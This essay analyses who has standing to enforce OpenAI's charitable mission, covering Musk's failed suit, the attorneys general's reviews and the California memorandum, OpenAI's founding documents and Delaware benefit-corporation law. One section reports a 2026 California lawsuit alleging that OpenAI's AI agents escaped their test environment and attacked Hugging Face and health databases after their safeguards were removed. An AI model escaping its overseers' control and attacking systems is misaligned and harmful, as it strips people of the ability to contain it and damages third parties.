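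Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and hidden how far it was going. Altman told him in 2019 that investors had been warned never to expect a profit. But the cap on their profits was more than $250 billion, and OpenAI moved all its employees and substantially all of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the size of the cap or the transfer. Musk said he understood what had happened only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public.

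In January the judge thought this dispute was close enough to need a trial. After the verdict, she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

The outcome suggests that a donor who thinks a charity is drifting away from its purpose will struggle to choose when to sue. If he sues when the charity sets up its first subsidiary, it can argue that nothing important has changed, and a judge may well agree. But if he waits until the change is unmistakable, the charity can argue that he should have sued over the first subsidiary. The problem is worse when the mission is to benefit humanity, because it may take many years to see whether a new structure serves that mission. Precise written terms help, because the donor can more easily tell when the charity has broken them.

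Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit because the result would create "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. That overstates the verdict, which was about when one donor sued and does not allow charities to abandon their purposes. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported in late May that Musk's lawyers were preparing for both the appeal and a possible second phase of the case, on his antitrust claims. Those claims could delay an appeal, since a party in federal court normally has to wait for a final judgment on the whole case unless the judge enters a separate one on part of it.

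Fortune reported that Gonzalez Rogers expected Musk to have a hard time on appeal. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings about what a person knew and when. But the Ninth Circuit could still consider standing, because federal judges must confirm that a plaintiff meets Article III's requirements even if neither side raises the issue. The court may reexamine Musk's use of donor-advised funds and could rule that he lacked standing to sue.

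### Other donors and founders

Until a higher court rules, the January decision is one federal trial judge's view of California law. It does not bind other federal judges or California's own courts. They could follow it or side with the judges who read *L.B. Research* more narrowly.

Musk gave less than a third of the contributions OpenAI received between 2016 and 2020, and other early donors could cite the decision. But they would need evidence that they had put conditions on their own gifts, and they would probably be too late as well, because most of what Musk should have noticed by 2021 was public. They might do better to challenge something new. If a donor had required in writing that OpenAI's nonprofit always control the business, and the nonprofit later sold that control, the donor could argue that the time limit for suing over the sale began with the sale.

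A founder who gave only time and ideas would have more trouble. Musk tried to rely on his guidance, reputation and professional network as well as his money. OpenAI replied that a trust needs property, and that knowledge, skill and labor are not property that anyone can hold in trust. That seems right, so founding a charity is not enough to give a person standing. The founder must also have given it property, or hold a position in it when the lawsuit begins.

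It is also unclear how much a donor can win. In *L.B. Research*, the donor sued to enforce the terms of its own gift, which had paid for one professorship. Musk gave $38 million to an organization whose business was worth $852 billion by the time of the trial, OPB reported, and he wanted the court to change who ran it. Gonzalez Rogers had planned a separate hearing on remedies, but the verdict made it unnecessary. She therefore never decided how much of what OpenAI later built could fall under a trust over one person's gifts.

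The ruling does not let members of the public sue OpenAI simply by giving it ten dollars. A gift without conditions would go to the charity's general purposes, and comment a would probably defeat the donor's claim. A California statute requires charities to use money raised from the public for the purpose they advertised, but the decisions OpenAI cited leave its enforcement to the attorney general and authorized relators. Someone who sent ten dollars on the written condition that OpenAI publish all its models would have a better argument in theory. But they could expect at most to enforce the condition on that ten dollars, and OpenAI could avoid the problem by returning the money.

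## What happens when enforcement rests with attorneys general?

If no director of the OpenAI Foundation sues, and no donor can prove that a gift came with conditions, enforcing the charity's purpose is up to the two attorneys general who supervise OpenAI, Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware. Both have dealt extensively with OpenAI since 2024.

### Letters and a petition

At first, outsiders mostly wrote letters. In January 2024, Public Citizen asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI, and it kept writing. In its third letter, which it summarized in *California's Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI's Non-Profit Status and Valuation*, it pointed out that OpenAI's safety leaders had left and that a group headed by chief executive Sam Altman had replaced their team.

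Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, after reports that OpenAI planned to restructure. On December 6, one of Bonta's deputies asked OpenAI to explain by January 8 how it would move assets out of the nonprofit and what those assets were worth. He reminded the company that they were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose." When The Markup asked whether OpenAI had answered, Bonta's office would not comment on an open investigation (*California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company*, 2025).

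On April 9, 2025, a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labor groups asked Bonta to sue. More than fifty organizations signed, according to the Economic Security Project (2025), one of the groups involved. Their *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) called on him to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of OpenAI's charitable assets, and have those assets transferred to independent nonprofits. Their precedent was the conversion of nonprofit health insurers and hospitals into businesses in the 1990s, when regulators made them fund new charities. Blue Cross of California, for example, gave two foundations more than $3 billion in stock.

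The petitioners accepted that OpenAI had lawfully moved its staff and research into a for-profit company in 2019, but only because the nonprofit's board kept control. The board tried to use that control in November 2023 by firing Altman. People with a financial interest in the company got the decision reversed and several directors replaced. In the petitioners' view, the nonprofit could by then no longer protect its assets, and OpenAI was now proposing to remove even the nonprofit's formal control.

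OpenAI's lawyers replied in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated May 15, that the petitioners were attacking a restructuring that nobody was contemplating. This was true by then, since OpenAI had announced ten days earlier that the nonprofit would keep control. But it was a little unfair, because OpenAI did intend to end the nonprofit's control when the petitioners wrote.

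The lawyers had a better argument about money, which was that nothing had left the charity. They said the nonprofit's main assets were its stakes in the for-profit business, which it had received in 2019 in exchange for assets of equal value, according to an independent valuation requested by its board. But a valuation requested by the board is weak evidence against the claim that the board could not stand up to investors, which is why the petitioners wanted the state to commission one. The lawyers also pointed out that the health cases rested on a California statute about nonprofits that run health facilities, and no such statute covers AI companies.

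It is hard to know how much the petition achieved. The coalition calls itself a driving force behind the change of plan. Jennings credited "engagement and prompting" by herself and Bonta, while OpenAI's lawyers mentioned talks with both civic leaders and the attorneys general. Musk was suing at the time, and former OpenAI employees sent the attorneys general their own open letter that April, Fortune reported. The petitioners got less than they had asked for. They had valued the charity's assets at up to $300 billion and wanted that value placed under independent control. In the later restructuring, the Foundation kept formal control and received a 26 percent stake worth about $130 billion, according to CalMatters (2025). CalMatters' sources thought the for-profit company could still end up making the decisions.

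### Why California would not make Musk a relator

While the petition was pending, Bonta's office also had to decide whether to let Musk and Shivon Zilis sue in the state's name. It refused on April 14, 2025, in a letter that OpenAI filed with the federal court the next day (OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025)).

Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, wrote that Musk's request did not serve the overall public interest of Californians. She added that Musk seemed to want the charity's assets for himself, whereas "as a general rule, a relator has no personal stake", as quoted in MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). Musk had bid for OpenAI in February, but his lawyer replied that he did not want to buy it if the nonprofit structure stayed as it was, according to Tong in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit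 against OpenAI*.

Noble's rule is almost the reverse of the special-interest rule. A private person who sues in her own right must have more at stake than the public does, but a relator should ordinarily have nothing at stake. The rules are compatible because a relator acts for the public rather than for herself. Someone who sues simply as a member of humanity has too little at stake to sue alone, but for the same reason she would make a suitable relator and would need only the attorney general's permission.

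If the attorney general refuses, a private party can do very little. Musk's lawyers asked Noble to reconsider and told the federal judge that they might ask a state court to review the decision (MLex's *Musk may seek state judicial review of California AG's choice* (2025)). In June, Noble replied that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration" and that she was responding only as a courtesy (MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025)). A court can sometimes correct a clear abuse of an official's discretion, but judges are very reluctant to make an attorney general sue or let a private party sue in the state's name.

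### The California memorandum

Bonta and OpenAI reached their agreement on October 27, 2025. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), Bonta promised not to object to the restructuring, and OpenAI accepted conditions on how it would run the new company. On safety and security, for example, the directors of OpenAI Group PBC must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop a model's release.

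The parties also settled a question that OpenAI's lawyers had avoided in May: whether California can supervise a charity incorporated in Delaware if it built up its assets in California. The petitioners had argued that it can. The lawyers declined to discuss the attorney general's authority, citing the "productive cooperation" between the two sides. Five months later, OpenAI signed a memorandum whose recitals describe Bonta as having primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits "such as the NFP" (OpenAI's own nonprofit). It would now be awkward for OpenAI to deny that authority in court.

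Most of the remaining terms concern information. Under paragraph 18, members of a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and the Group's senior staff every quarter. Under paragraph 19, the nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to

- a change of control of the Group;
- a change to the Group's mission;
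- an amendment that removes the nonprofit's sole right to appoint the Group's directors, or materially weakens the special Class N shares that carry that right;
- moving either organization's headquarters out of California.

Paragraph 2 lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give up the Class N shares, so an attorney general who received notice and disagreed would have to go to court to stop it. Twenty-one days is a short time to prepare. Jennings needed more than a year to review the 2025 restructuring, and in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said his office had spent a year and a half on its own review. Paragraph 20 helps him somewhat. A notice that leaves out material facts does not count as filed, so the 21 days would not begin, and he can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

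Paragraph 19's list of changes that require notice omits a change to the nonprofit's own mission. This omission probably matters less than it seems to, because paragraph 3 requires that mission to be identical to the Group's. The board could hardly change the nonprofit's mission without also changing the Group's, which would require notice.

### Could an outsider enforce the memorandum?

A would-be plaintiff is most likely to be interested in Paragraph 5, under which the nonprofit's board owes duties to the nonprofit, to the mission, and to its "public beneficiaries". If those beneficiaries are all of humanity, OpenAI has agreed in writing that its directors owe duties to everyone alive.

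Paragraph 5 does not let everyone sue, because a charity's beneficiaries ordinarily cannot enforce the duties it owes them. The paragraph also describes the duties as owed "in accordance with Delaware law", and in *Wier* a Delaware judge gave the attorney general the exclusive power to enforce a charity's purpose. Someone who relied on the paragraph in court would therefore be pointing the judge to the rule least favorable to her.

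She might instead argue that the memorandum is a contract made for her benefit. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), California's Supreme Court held that an outsider can enforce a contract only if a motivating purpose of the parties was to benefit her, and if her lawsuit would fit the contract's aims and the parties' reasonable expectations. Helping the public was surely among Bonta's purposes. But people who benefit from a government contract as members of the public have had little success suing to enforce it. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), companies had promised the federal government that they would train and hire disadvantaged residents of East Los Angeles. The same court held that those residents, a far smaller and better-defined group than humanity, could not sue when the companies failed to do so.

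The memorandum's other terms make a suit even less promising. Paragraph 23 applies the terms "only to the Parties". In paragraph 24, both parties agree to take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the paragraph mentions no one else. Under paragraph 27, they can end the whole agreement by written consent, and nothing requires them to tell the public first. They are very unlikely to have expected outsiders to enforce promises that the parties could cancel between themselves. No court seems to have decided whether an outsider can enforce the memorandum, but one who sued would very probably lose.

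Under paragraph 23, the agreement gives outsiders no rights, but it also takes none away. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize" OpenAI's conduct with a "hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). "Hastily" is an odd description because the deal followed long reviews, but he was right that it did not bind Musk, whose case went to trial six months later.

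The memorandum could also help someone who already has standing. Under Judge Garland's reasoning in *He Depu*, a contract's limits on outsiders do not determine who may enforce a trustee's duties. A dissenting director of the Foundation could sue under section 5142 for breach of the charity's purpose and cite the memorandum as evidence of what OpenAI had said that purpose required. In practice, everyone else can use it only as a checklist for complaints to Bonta.

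### Delaware's statement

The day after Bonta's agreement, Jennings's office announced that she had issued a statement of no objection (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Her conditions are largely the same as his: the nonprofit appoints and removes the Group's directors, the safety committee stays with the nonprofit, and the attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

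The announcement is more direct than the California memorandum about whom the attorney general represents. It states that in Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, "i.e., 'all of humanity' in the case of OpenAI". This account of the law is correct but rather startling, because it makes the attorney general of a state with about a million residents the legal representative, for this purpose, of more than eight billion people. Nearly all of them have never heard of her and cannot dismiss her.

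Jennings also hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to examine the transaction. Bonta's promise not to object relied in part on OpenAI's own representation that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit. The two offices coordinated their reviews, so California presumably benefited somewhat from Delaware's advisers. But the announcement gives no figure for what the nonprofit gave up or what it should have received, and critics were still asking for one in 2026.

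### The request for a new valuation

The coalition behind the 2025 petition, now called EyesOnOpenAI, wrote to Bonta again during the Musk trial. In the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a release dated May 6, the coalition asked him to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public. It also asked him to check whether the Foundation was following the memorandum and had sufficiently independent governance.

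The coalition relied heavily on evidence from the trial. It cited text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, which it said raised the question of whether Microsoft had picked OpenAI's board. Orson Aguilar, a coalition member, said there was growing evidence that OpenAI had "withheld important facts" from Bonta while seeking his approval.

Aguilar's accusation matters more than the others because Bonta agreed not to object only on the condition that OpenAI had left out no fact material to his review (paragraph 22). He also reserved all his rights (paragraph 28). If OpenAI did conceal such a fact, his promise no longer holds. The coalition did not prove that it had, and embarrassing messages are not necessarily material facts about a restructuring. Even with proof, Bonta would find it much harder to undo a completed transaction than to stop one before it closes, because investors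 have put money into the new company.

The coalition sent Bonta another letter after the jury rejected Musk's case, ArcaMax reported. In July it turned to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates sales of shares. It urged the SEC in Fortune (2026) to pause the sale or attach conditions to it until OpenAI fully disclosed the risks in its governance. Because the SEC's job is to protect investors, the coalition had to describe the nonprofit's power over the business as something that might cost shareholders money, although its real complaint was closer to the opposite, that the nonprofit had too little power.

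### The suit of November 2026

California Attorney General Bonta did sue OpenAI on November 16, 2026, but over the July attack on Hugging Face. He had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants.

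Bonta alleged that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their usual safeguards for testing, and missed signs that they had escaped from the test environment. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI said it found out only when Hugging Face got in touch. OpenAI had since admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that Bonta was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

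The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a law on public nuisances, which are conditions that harm a community or a large number of people. It cites neither section 5142 nor the act under which Bonta supervises charities. A charity argument could still fit, because a plaintiff can use the unfair competition law to pursue breaches of other statutes. But the complaint's introduction refers to OpenAI as "a leading artificial intelligence business" and does not mention its mission or the memorandum. Neither Boone nor Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) describes a charity claim.

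Bonta had good reasons to choose these laws. A judge can more easily decide whether a company contained its software than what is good for humanity. To prove a public nuisance, Bonta has to show that OpenAI's testing endangers people. To prove a breach of charitable purpose, he would have to show that the testing was inconsistent with ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and OpenAI would answer that nobody can make powerful models safe without testing them.

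That choice matters for the mission because Bonta could have brought the same case against a company that had never promised to benefit anyone. If he wins, the court may order OpenAI to test its models more carefully without deciding what the charity's purpose requires, and a loss will not show that OpenAI has kept to that purpose. Either way, the courts will not have addressed whether the Foundation's directors are doing their job, even though accusing OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety sounds much like accusing the directors of not doing it.

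When an attorney general recovers money for breach of a charitable trust, the office usually tries to restore it to the charity. Bonta instead wants civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, payable to the government, and wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Whatever the Foundation had to pay would come out of the charitable assets that Bonta's office is supposed to protect. The penalties might be fairly small compared with those assets. If a court counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Headwaters Wire reports from the attack as a separate violation, each defendant could owe about $44 million. Nobody has yet put a figure on the profits.

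More plaintiffs can sue under general law. Florida's attorney general does not supervise OpenAI's nonprofit, but has sued both the Foundation and the Group under Florida's consumer protection law and common law (Florida Attorney General). In California, private people can also sue over a public nuisance if it is "specially injurious" to them, a requirement that resembles the special-interest rule. Hugging Face would have a good argument that it meets this requirement. General law may be more useful than the mission against most of what people fear from OpenAI, but it does not cover a decision that harms nobody in particular, such as selling the Foundation's control of the business.

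Bonta could still bring a charity case, because in the memorandum he agreed only to let the restructuring go ahead and reserved everything else. The facts he has alleged might support a later claim that the directors neglected their duties, but he would decide whether to bring it, and no beneficiary could force him to.

### Rivals and critics

The main argument for leaving this decision to an official is that the people most eager to sue a charity may have poor motives. Musk owned a competing AI company when he applied to be a relator. Meta, another competitor, wrote to Bonta in December 2024 and urged him to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Lawsuits by rivals could slow a charity down at critical moments, whether or not it had done anything wrong. An attorney general can use whatever is true in a rival's letter and ignore the rest.

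Keeping out rivals who stand to profit is a real advantage, and OpenAI has tried to use it. Its lawyers told Bonta that the petitioners' positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". But the petitioners are a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and unions that does not make AI models, and an argument is not wrong because a competitor also makes it. The rule that excludes Musk also excludes the coalition, because it lets the attorney general decide whether any outsider can sue, including those who do not stand to profit.

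Leaving enforcement to attorneys general also doesn't keep competitors from appealing to them. In April 2026, weeks before the Musk trial, OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware*, 2026). Each side has therefore tried to enlist the state against the other. An attorney general is better placed than a jury to see through such requests, but has to answer them with whatever staff the office has.

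### Who gets to see the evidence

Attorneys general can demand documents before they sue. A private plaintiff generally has to file a lawsuit and survive a motion to dismiss before she can force anyone to hand over many documents, and in charity cases she often loses on standing before she gets that far. This is probably the best practical reason to prefer enforcement by an official, because showing that a board has neglected its mission usually requires the board's own papers.

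An attorney general's subpoena power is useful only to the extent that the recipient complies. In his November complaint, Bonta said OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta's account is right, the company gave him very little a year after agreeing, in paragraph 18, to provide "timely information about its operations". An attorney general can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena. But if his office has trouble finding out what happened inside OpenAI, outsiders have almost no chance of doing so.

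Musk's case failed, but the public learned more from it than from the two official reviews, even though Noble had judged Musk, a wealthy competitor, unfit to represent the public. The case produced sworn testimony and private messages that anyone could read, and the coalition used them to ask Bonta to reopen his deal. The attorneys general may have seen much of this material during their reviews, but if so, they did not release it.

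The memorandum does little to change this. The Group must publish an annual report on progress toward its mission, but the quarterly meetings are private, and nothing requires the attorney general to publish a notice he receives under paragraph 19. If the Foundation gave notice that it would sell its control of the Group, a grantee or an expert who could tell Bonta why the sale is a mistake might not hear of it until the 21 days were over. An attorney general may have to keep business secrets, but he could at least announce that he has received a notice, since nothing in the memorandum prevents it.

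### Elected by a few, responsible for everyone

Defenders of public enforcement also point to accountability, since voters can replace an attorney general who neglects charities but not a self-appointed private plaintiff. California and Delaware both held elections for attorney general in November 2026, and Bonta filed his suit thirteen days later.

This argument is fairly good for most charities, since the people a local hospital serves, for example, are roughly the people who elect the official who oversees it. It is much weaker for OpenAI. California and Delaware together have about 40 million residents, or around half of one percent of humanity, and the rest of OpenAI's beneficiaries can't vote in either state. Those who can vote are choosing an official who also handles crime, consumer fraud and lawsuits against the federal government, so probably few of them base their vote on how a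 single charity is governed.

An elected official also has local interests to consider, and the California memorandum includes several. Its recitals mention thousands of jobs, "over a billion dollars" a year in economic benefit to the state, and more tax revenue. Paragraph 19 requires the same notice for moving a headquarters out of California as for changing the mission. When Bonta announced the deal, he listed three achievements: protecting charitable assets, putting safety first, and securing a commitment that OpenAI would "remain right here in California".

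None of this is improper, because a state attorney general works for the state. Others have also argued in terms of California's interests. The petitioners introduced themselves as advocates for "the Californian public", and OpenAI's reply listed its partnerships with Californian charities. Noble judged Musk's application by the interests of Californians. But when a charity's purpose covers everyone, what is good for the state and what is good for the beneficiaries can differ. Suppose the safest course for humanity were for OpenAI to stop training large models for two years and lay off half its staff. The Foundation's directors would be free to choose that, and perhaps obliged to. An attorney general who had just praised the company's hiring plans might be reluctant to make them do it.

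The text provides some protection against this. Paragraph 1 makes the promise to stay in California subject to the board's ability to advance the mission, so the mission comes first if the two conflict. Delaware's announcement contains nothing about jobs, and Delaware has less to gain from OpenAI's offices than California does. If Bonta were too protective of a large employer, Jennings could still act, although they have so far acted together.

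The November suit is the best evidence that local interests have not captured Bonta's office. He sued one of the state's most valuable companies a little over a year after welcoming its commitment to stay, and he asked the court to take away some of its profits. The victims he listed included foreign governments whose health databases OpenAI's agents had entered. Californians also have an interest in stopping such attacks, so the case did not require him to choose between them and the rest of the world, a choice he has not yet had to make in public.

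## Did the authors of AI companies' charters plan for enforcement?

Bonta and Jennings supervise OpenAI because charity law gives attorneys general that job, whether or not a charity's founders have thought about it. Founders can still address enforcement in the documents that create an organization. OpenAI's founders had the chance to do so in 2015, and the founders of Anthropic, which has never been a charity, had it later.

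Founders may decide who controls an organization without considering who can sue it. The OpenAI Foundation's board controls OpenAI Group PBC because it can dismiss the Group's directors. That power doesn't protect the mission if the Foundation's own board loses interest in it. Someone then needs standing to sue the board. The founders may have stated who that should be, left clues about what they expected, or left no evidence.

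### Altman's emails and OpenAI's first documents

In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Musk about a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought they could set it up "so that the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit", and said they would "comply with/aggressively support all regulation". The email appears in Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter that former OpenAI employees, law professors and others sent to the two attorneys general in April 2025.

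A month later Altman emailed Musk to propose that five people, including the two of them, govern the project and decide how to use the technology when it was not obvious what "the good of the world" required. Musk replied, "Agree on all." Altman had therefore noticed that the phrase was vague and that someone would have to interpret it, and he gave that job to the people in charge. The only outside check he mentioned in either email was regulation.

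OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit's lawyers sent to California's attorney general, includes its first certificate of incorporation and its bylaws. The certificate, dated December 8, 2015, dedicates OpenAI's property "irrevocably" to its purposes and forbids private gain. If OpenAI dissolves, its remaining property must go to another charity or to a government.

OpenAI's certificate does not name the charity that would receive the assets. In *L.B. Research*, the donor's agreement named a second medical school that would get the money if UCLA broke the conditions. If the certificate had named a charity in the same way, that charity might have claimed a reversionary interest under section 5142. Because any charity in the country could receive the assets, none has a claim.

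The bylaws, which took effect on January 4, 2016, make OpenAI's directors its members, but only while they remain directors. This is why Musk stopped being a member when he left the board. The certificate, however, states that OpenAI has no members, and a Delaware certificate prevails over bylaws that conflict with it, so OpenAI may have had none. California's statute lets a member sue in a charity's name, so a museum with thousands of voting members could have thousands of possible plaintiffs. At OpenAI, membership made little difference to who could sue, because every member was already a director.

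According to the registration form, OpenAI had three directors in August 2017 (Christopher Clark, Musk and Altman) and one other officer, Jonathan Levy. Apparently only these four held positions that would have let them sue over OpenAI's purpose.

Even directors would have had reason to hesitate before suing. OpenAI's bylaws let the members, who were the directors, remove any director at any time, with or without cause. *Turner v. Victoria* protects a director who has already sued, but not one who has only threatened to. OpenAI could pay the legal costs of a director who started a case only if the board first authorized it, so a dissenter would have paid her own lawyers unless the colleagues she was suing agreed to cover them. The bylaws also allowed a board of one, which would leave no other director to object.

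Bylaws often contain terms like these, so they are poor evidence that anyone wanted to discourage lawsuits. The same is true of a clause that lets OpenAI keep "complete control and discretion" over every donation unless the board decides otherwise. Its lawyers probably included that clause for tax reasons, but it would be a problem for a donor who relied on emails to show that a gift came with conditions.

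### A duty to humanity

In 2018 OpenAI published a statement of principles called the OpenAI Charter. The nonprofit's legal charter is a separate document, the certificate of incorporation. The OpenAI Charter includes the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests first, and the person owed the duty can normally sue over a breach, as a client can sue a lawyer. Charities are an exception, and the OpenAI Charter does not explain how humanity would enforce the duty.

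Altman seems to have expected the public to hold OpenAI to its Charter through criticism, which requires no standing, rather than through the courts. Not for Private Gain quotes his 2018 remark about the Charter that "we made this public so the public would hold us accountable to that". This is about the clearest statement of intent on enforcement from anyone at OpenAI. When Altman described OpenAI's safeguards to Congress in May 2023, he listed the nonprofit's control, its directors' duty to the mission, a mostly independent board and a cap on investors' profits. He did not mention anyone outside OpenAI who could enforce them.

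The Charter gained some legal force through contracts. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that all investors and employees would sign agreements putting the Charter first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governs an affiliate, opens with a warning that the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". An investor who signs such an agreement will find it hard to sue OpenAI for putting safety ahead of returns.

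The agreements do not help anyone who wants to sue OpenAI for putting returns ahead of safety. So the lawyers had thought carefully about lawsuits over the mission, but only about ones they wanted to prevent.

### What the 2020 amendment changed

When OpenAI changed its stated purpose in April 2020 from benefiting "the public" to benefiting "all of humanity", ordinary beneficiaries already had no argument for standing. Open-source developers had a weak one and lost it, at least for money OpenAI received afterward. Later donors also lost a little. Someone who gave in 2021 hoping OpenAI would publish its models could no longer cite the certificate's promise to "seek to open source" its technology, and would have needed a separate written promise.

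The amendment probably mattered more to the merits. The 2015 purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. A board that sold the business and spent the proceeds on AI research elsewhere could have argued that it was still doing that. The 2020 purpose instead requires the board to "ensure" a result. Not for Private Gain relied on this wording to argue that no sale price could make up for losing control of a leading AI company. It compared such a sale to a nuclear-safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

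If that argument is right, the amendment helped the few people who can sue, such as a dissenting director or an attorney general. But their cases would also be harder to prove, because it is much easier to show that a charity has stopped funding research than to show that a decision will stop AI from benefiting everyone.

The amendment is also poor evidence that OpenAI wanted to prevent the public from suing, since it would not have served that aim.

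### Why the documents are silent

The 2015 certificate, the bylaws and the Charter name no one outside OpenAI as an enforcer of its mission. The most likely reason is that the attorney general can sue regardless of what a charity's documents contain, and lawyers rarely add a clause for something the law already provides. By 2016 OpenAI was using Adler & Colvin, a San Francisco firm that specializes in nonprofits and would certainly have known this.

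The bylaws mention California's attorney general only to say that OpenAI must have an audit committee, and its board must review executive pay, in years when OpenAI has to register with his office. These rules suggest that whoever drafted the bylaws expected official supervision.

OpenAI filed its California charity registration more than eighteen months late. A charity must register there within thirty days of first receiving assets. OpenAI gave that date as January 7, 2016, but the attorney general's office received the form on August 28, 2017. The form also asks a charity based in another state whether anyone monitors it in its home state. OpenAI's answer describes its research and its hope to "openly share its plans and capabilities", but does not mention Delaware's attorney general. This might mean only that a new organization was slow with its paperwork, but it does suggest that nobody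 at OpenAI regarded the attorney general as an important part of the plan.

The evidence does not show whether the founders left out private enforcers on purpose or forgot them. One clause in the bylaws slightly supports the view that they did it on purpose, because it shows that the drafters knew outsiders can have enforceable rights against a charity. It lets the board withdraw a grant, but subject to "any rights of third parties under any contract relating to such grant". The Iowa nonprofit enforced roughly that right when a trust withdrew money it had promised. The drafters preserved such rights for grantees and created nothing similar for the mission. But preserving a right that exists anyway takes no particular plan, and inventing a new one would have been unusual for any charity.

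### Stockholders of OpenAI Group

OpenAI Group PBC is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and the state's law on such companies is much more explicit. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit as a positive effect on people, communities or interests "other than stockholders in their capacities as stockholders". Section 365(a) requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in its certificate of incorporation.

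The public benefit has to go to people other than stockholders, but under section 365(b), a director owes no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the benefit or because the company's conduct affects them. Under section 367, only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they must own, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 percent.

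At the $852 billion valuation that OPB reported during the Musk trial, the 2 percent of OpenAI Group needed to sue would cost about $17 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft own far more than that, and smaller investors could combine their shares to reach it. If the Group listed its shares, the threshold would fall to $2 million in stock, and an AI safety organization that could not sue as a beneficiary could buy enough to sue as an investor.

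An organization that wanted to sue on the company's behalf would have to plan ahead. Section 367 leaves in place the usual conditions for derivative suits, including section 327, which generally requires the plaintiff to have owned shares when the disputed decision took place. An organization that bought shares only after the company had plainly abandoned its mission would usually be too late to sue over that decision.

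Such a suit would also probably lose. Section 365(b) protects directors who inform themselves and have no personal stake in a decision, unless nobody of "ordinary, sound judgment" would approve of it. Suppose the Group's board read the safety reports, had no personal conflict, and released a model early to keep up with a competitor. A plaintiff would have to show that no sensible person would have approved that balance. Under Section 365(c), a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith if the directors had no conflict of interest, unless the certificate provides otherwise. Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for most other breaches, so even a winning plaintiff might get an order against the company but no money from its directors.

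Stockholders can use the same right to demand more profit. Not for Private Gain objected to OpenAI's original restructuring plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control, largely because of this possibility. The signatories argued that elected officials could enforce the nonprofit's duty to the public, but that the new company's directors would owe the public no such duty. Only investors could sue over how the directors balanced profit against the mission, and they would have "strong financial incentives" to favor returns. The signatories urged the attorneys general to ask OpenAI who would have recourse if the company did something clearly harmful to humanity. They also asked that attorneys general, directors and "parties with a special interest" all be able to enforce the duty to the mission, which is more than OpenAI's own documents had ever promised.

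The objection is weaker against the structure OpenAI adopted. The Foundation still appoints the Group's directors, so an attorney general can sue the Foundation's board if it neglects that power. The Foundation also owns about 26 percent of the Group's stock and could bring a section 367 suit, though replacing the directors would be simpler. The lenient standard in section 365(b) protects a board that favors the mission as well as one that favors profit. An investor who complained that OpenAI had spent too much on safety would face the same difficulty as the safety organization.

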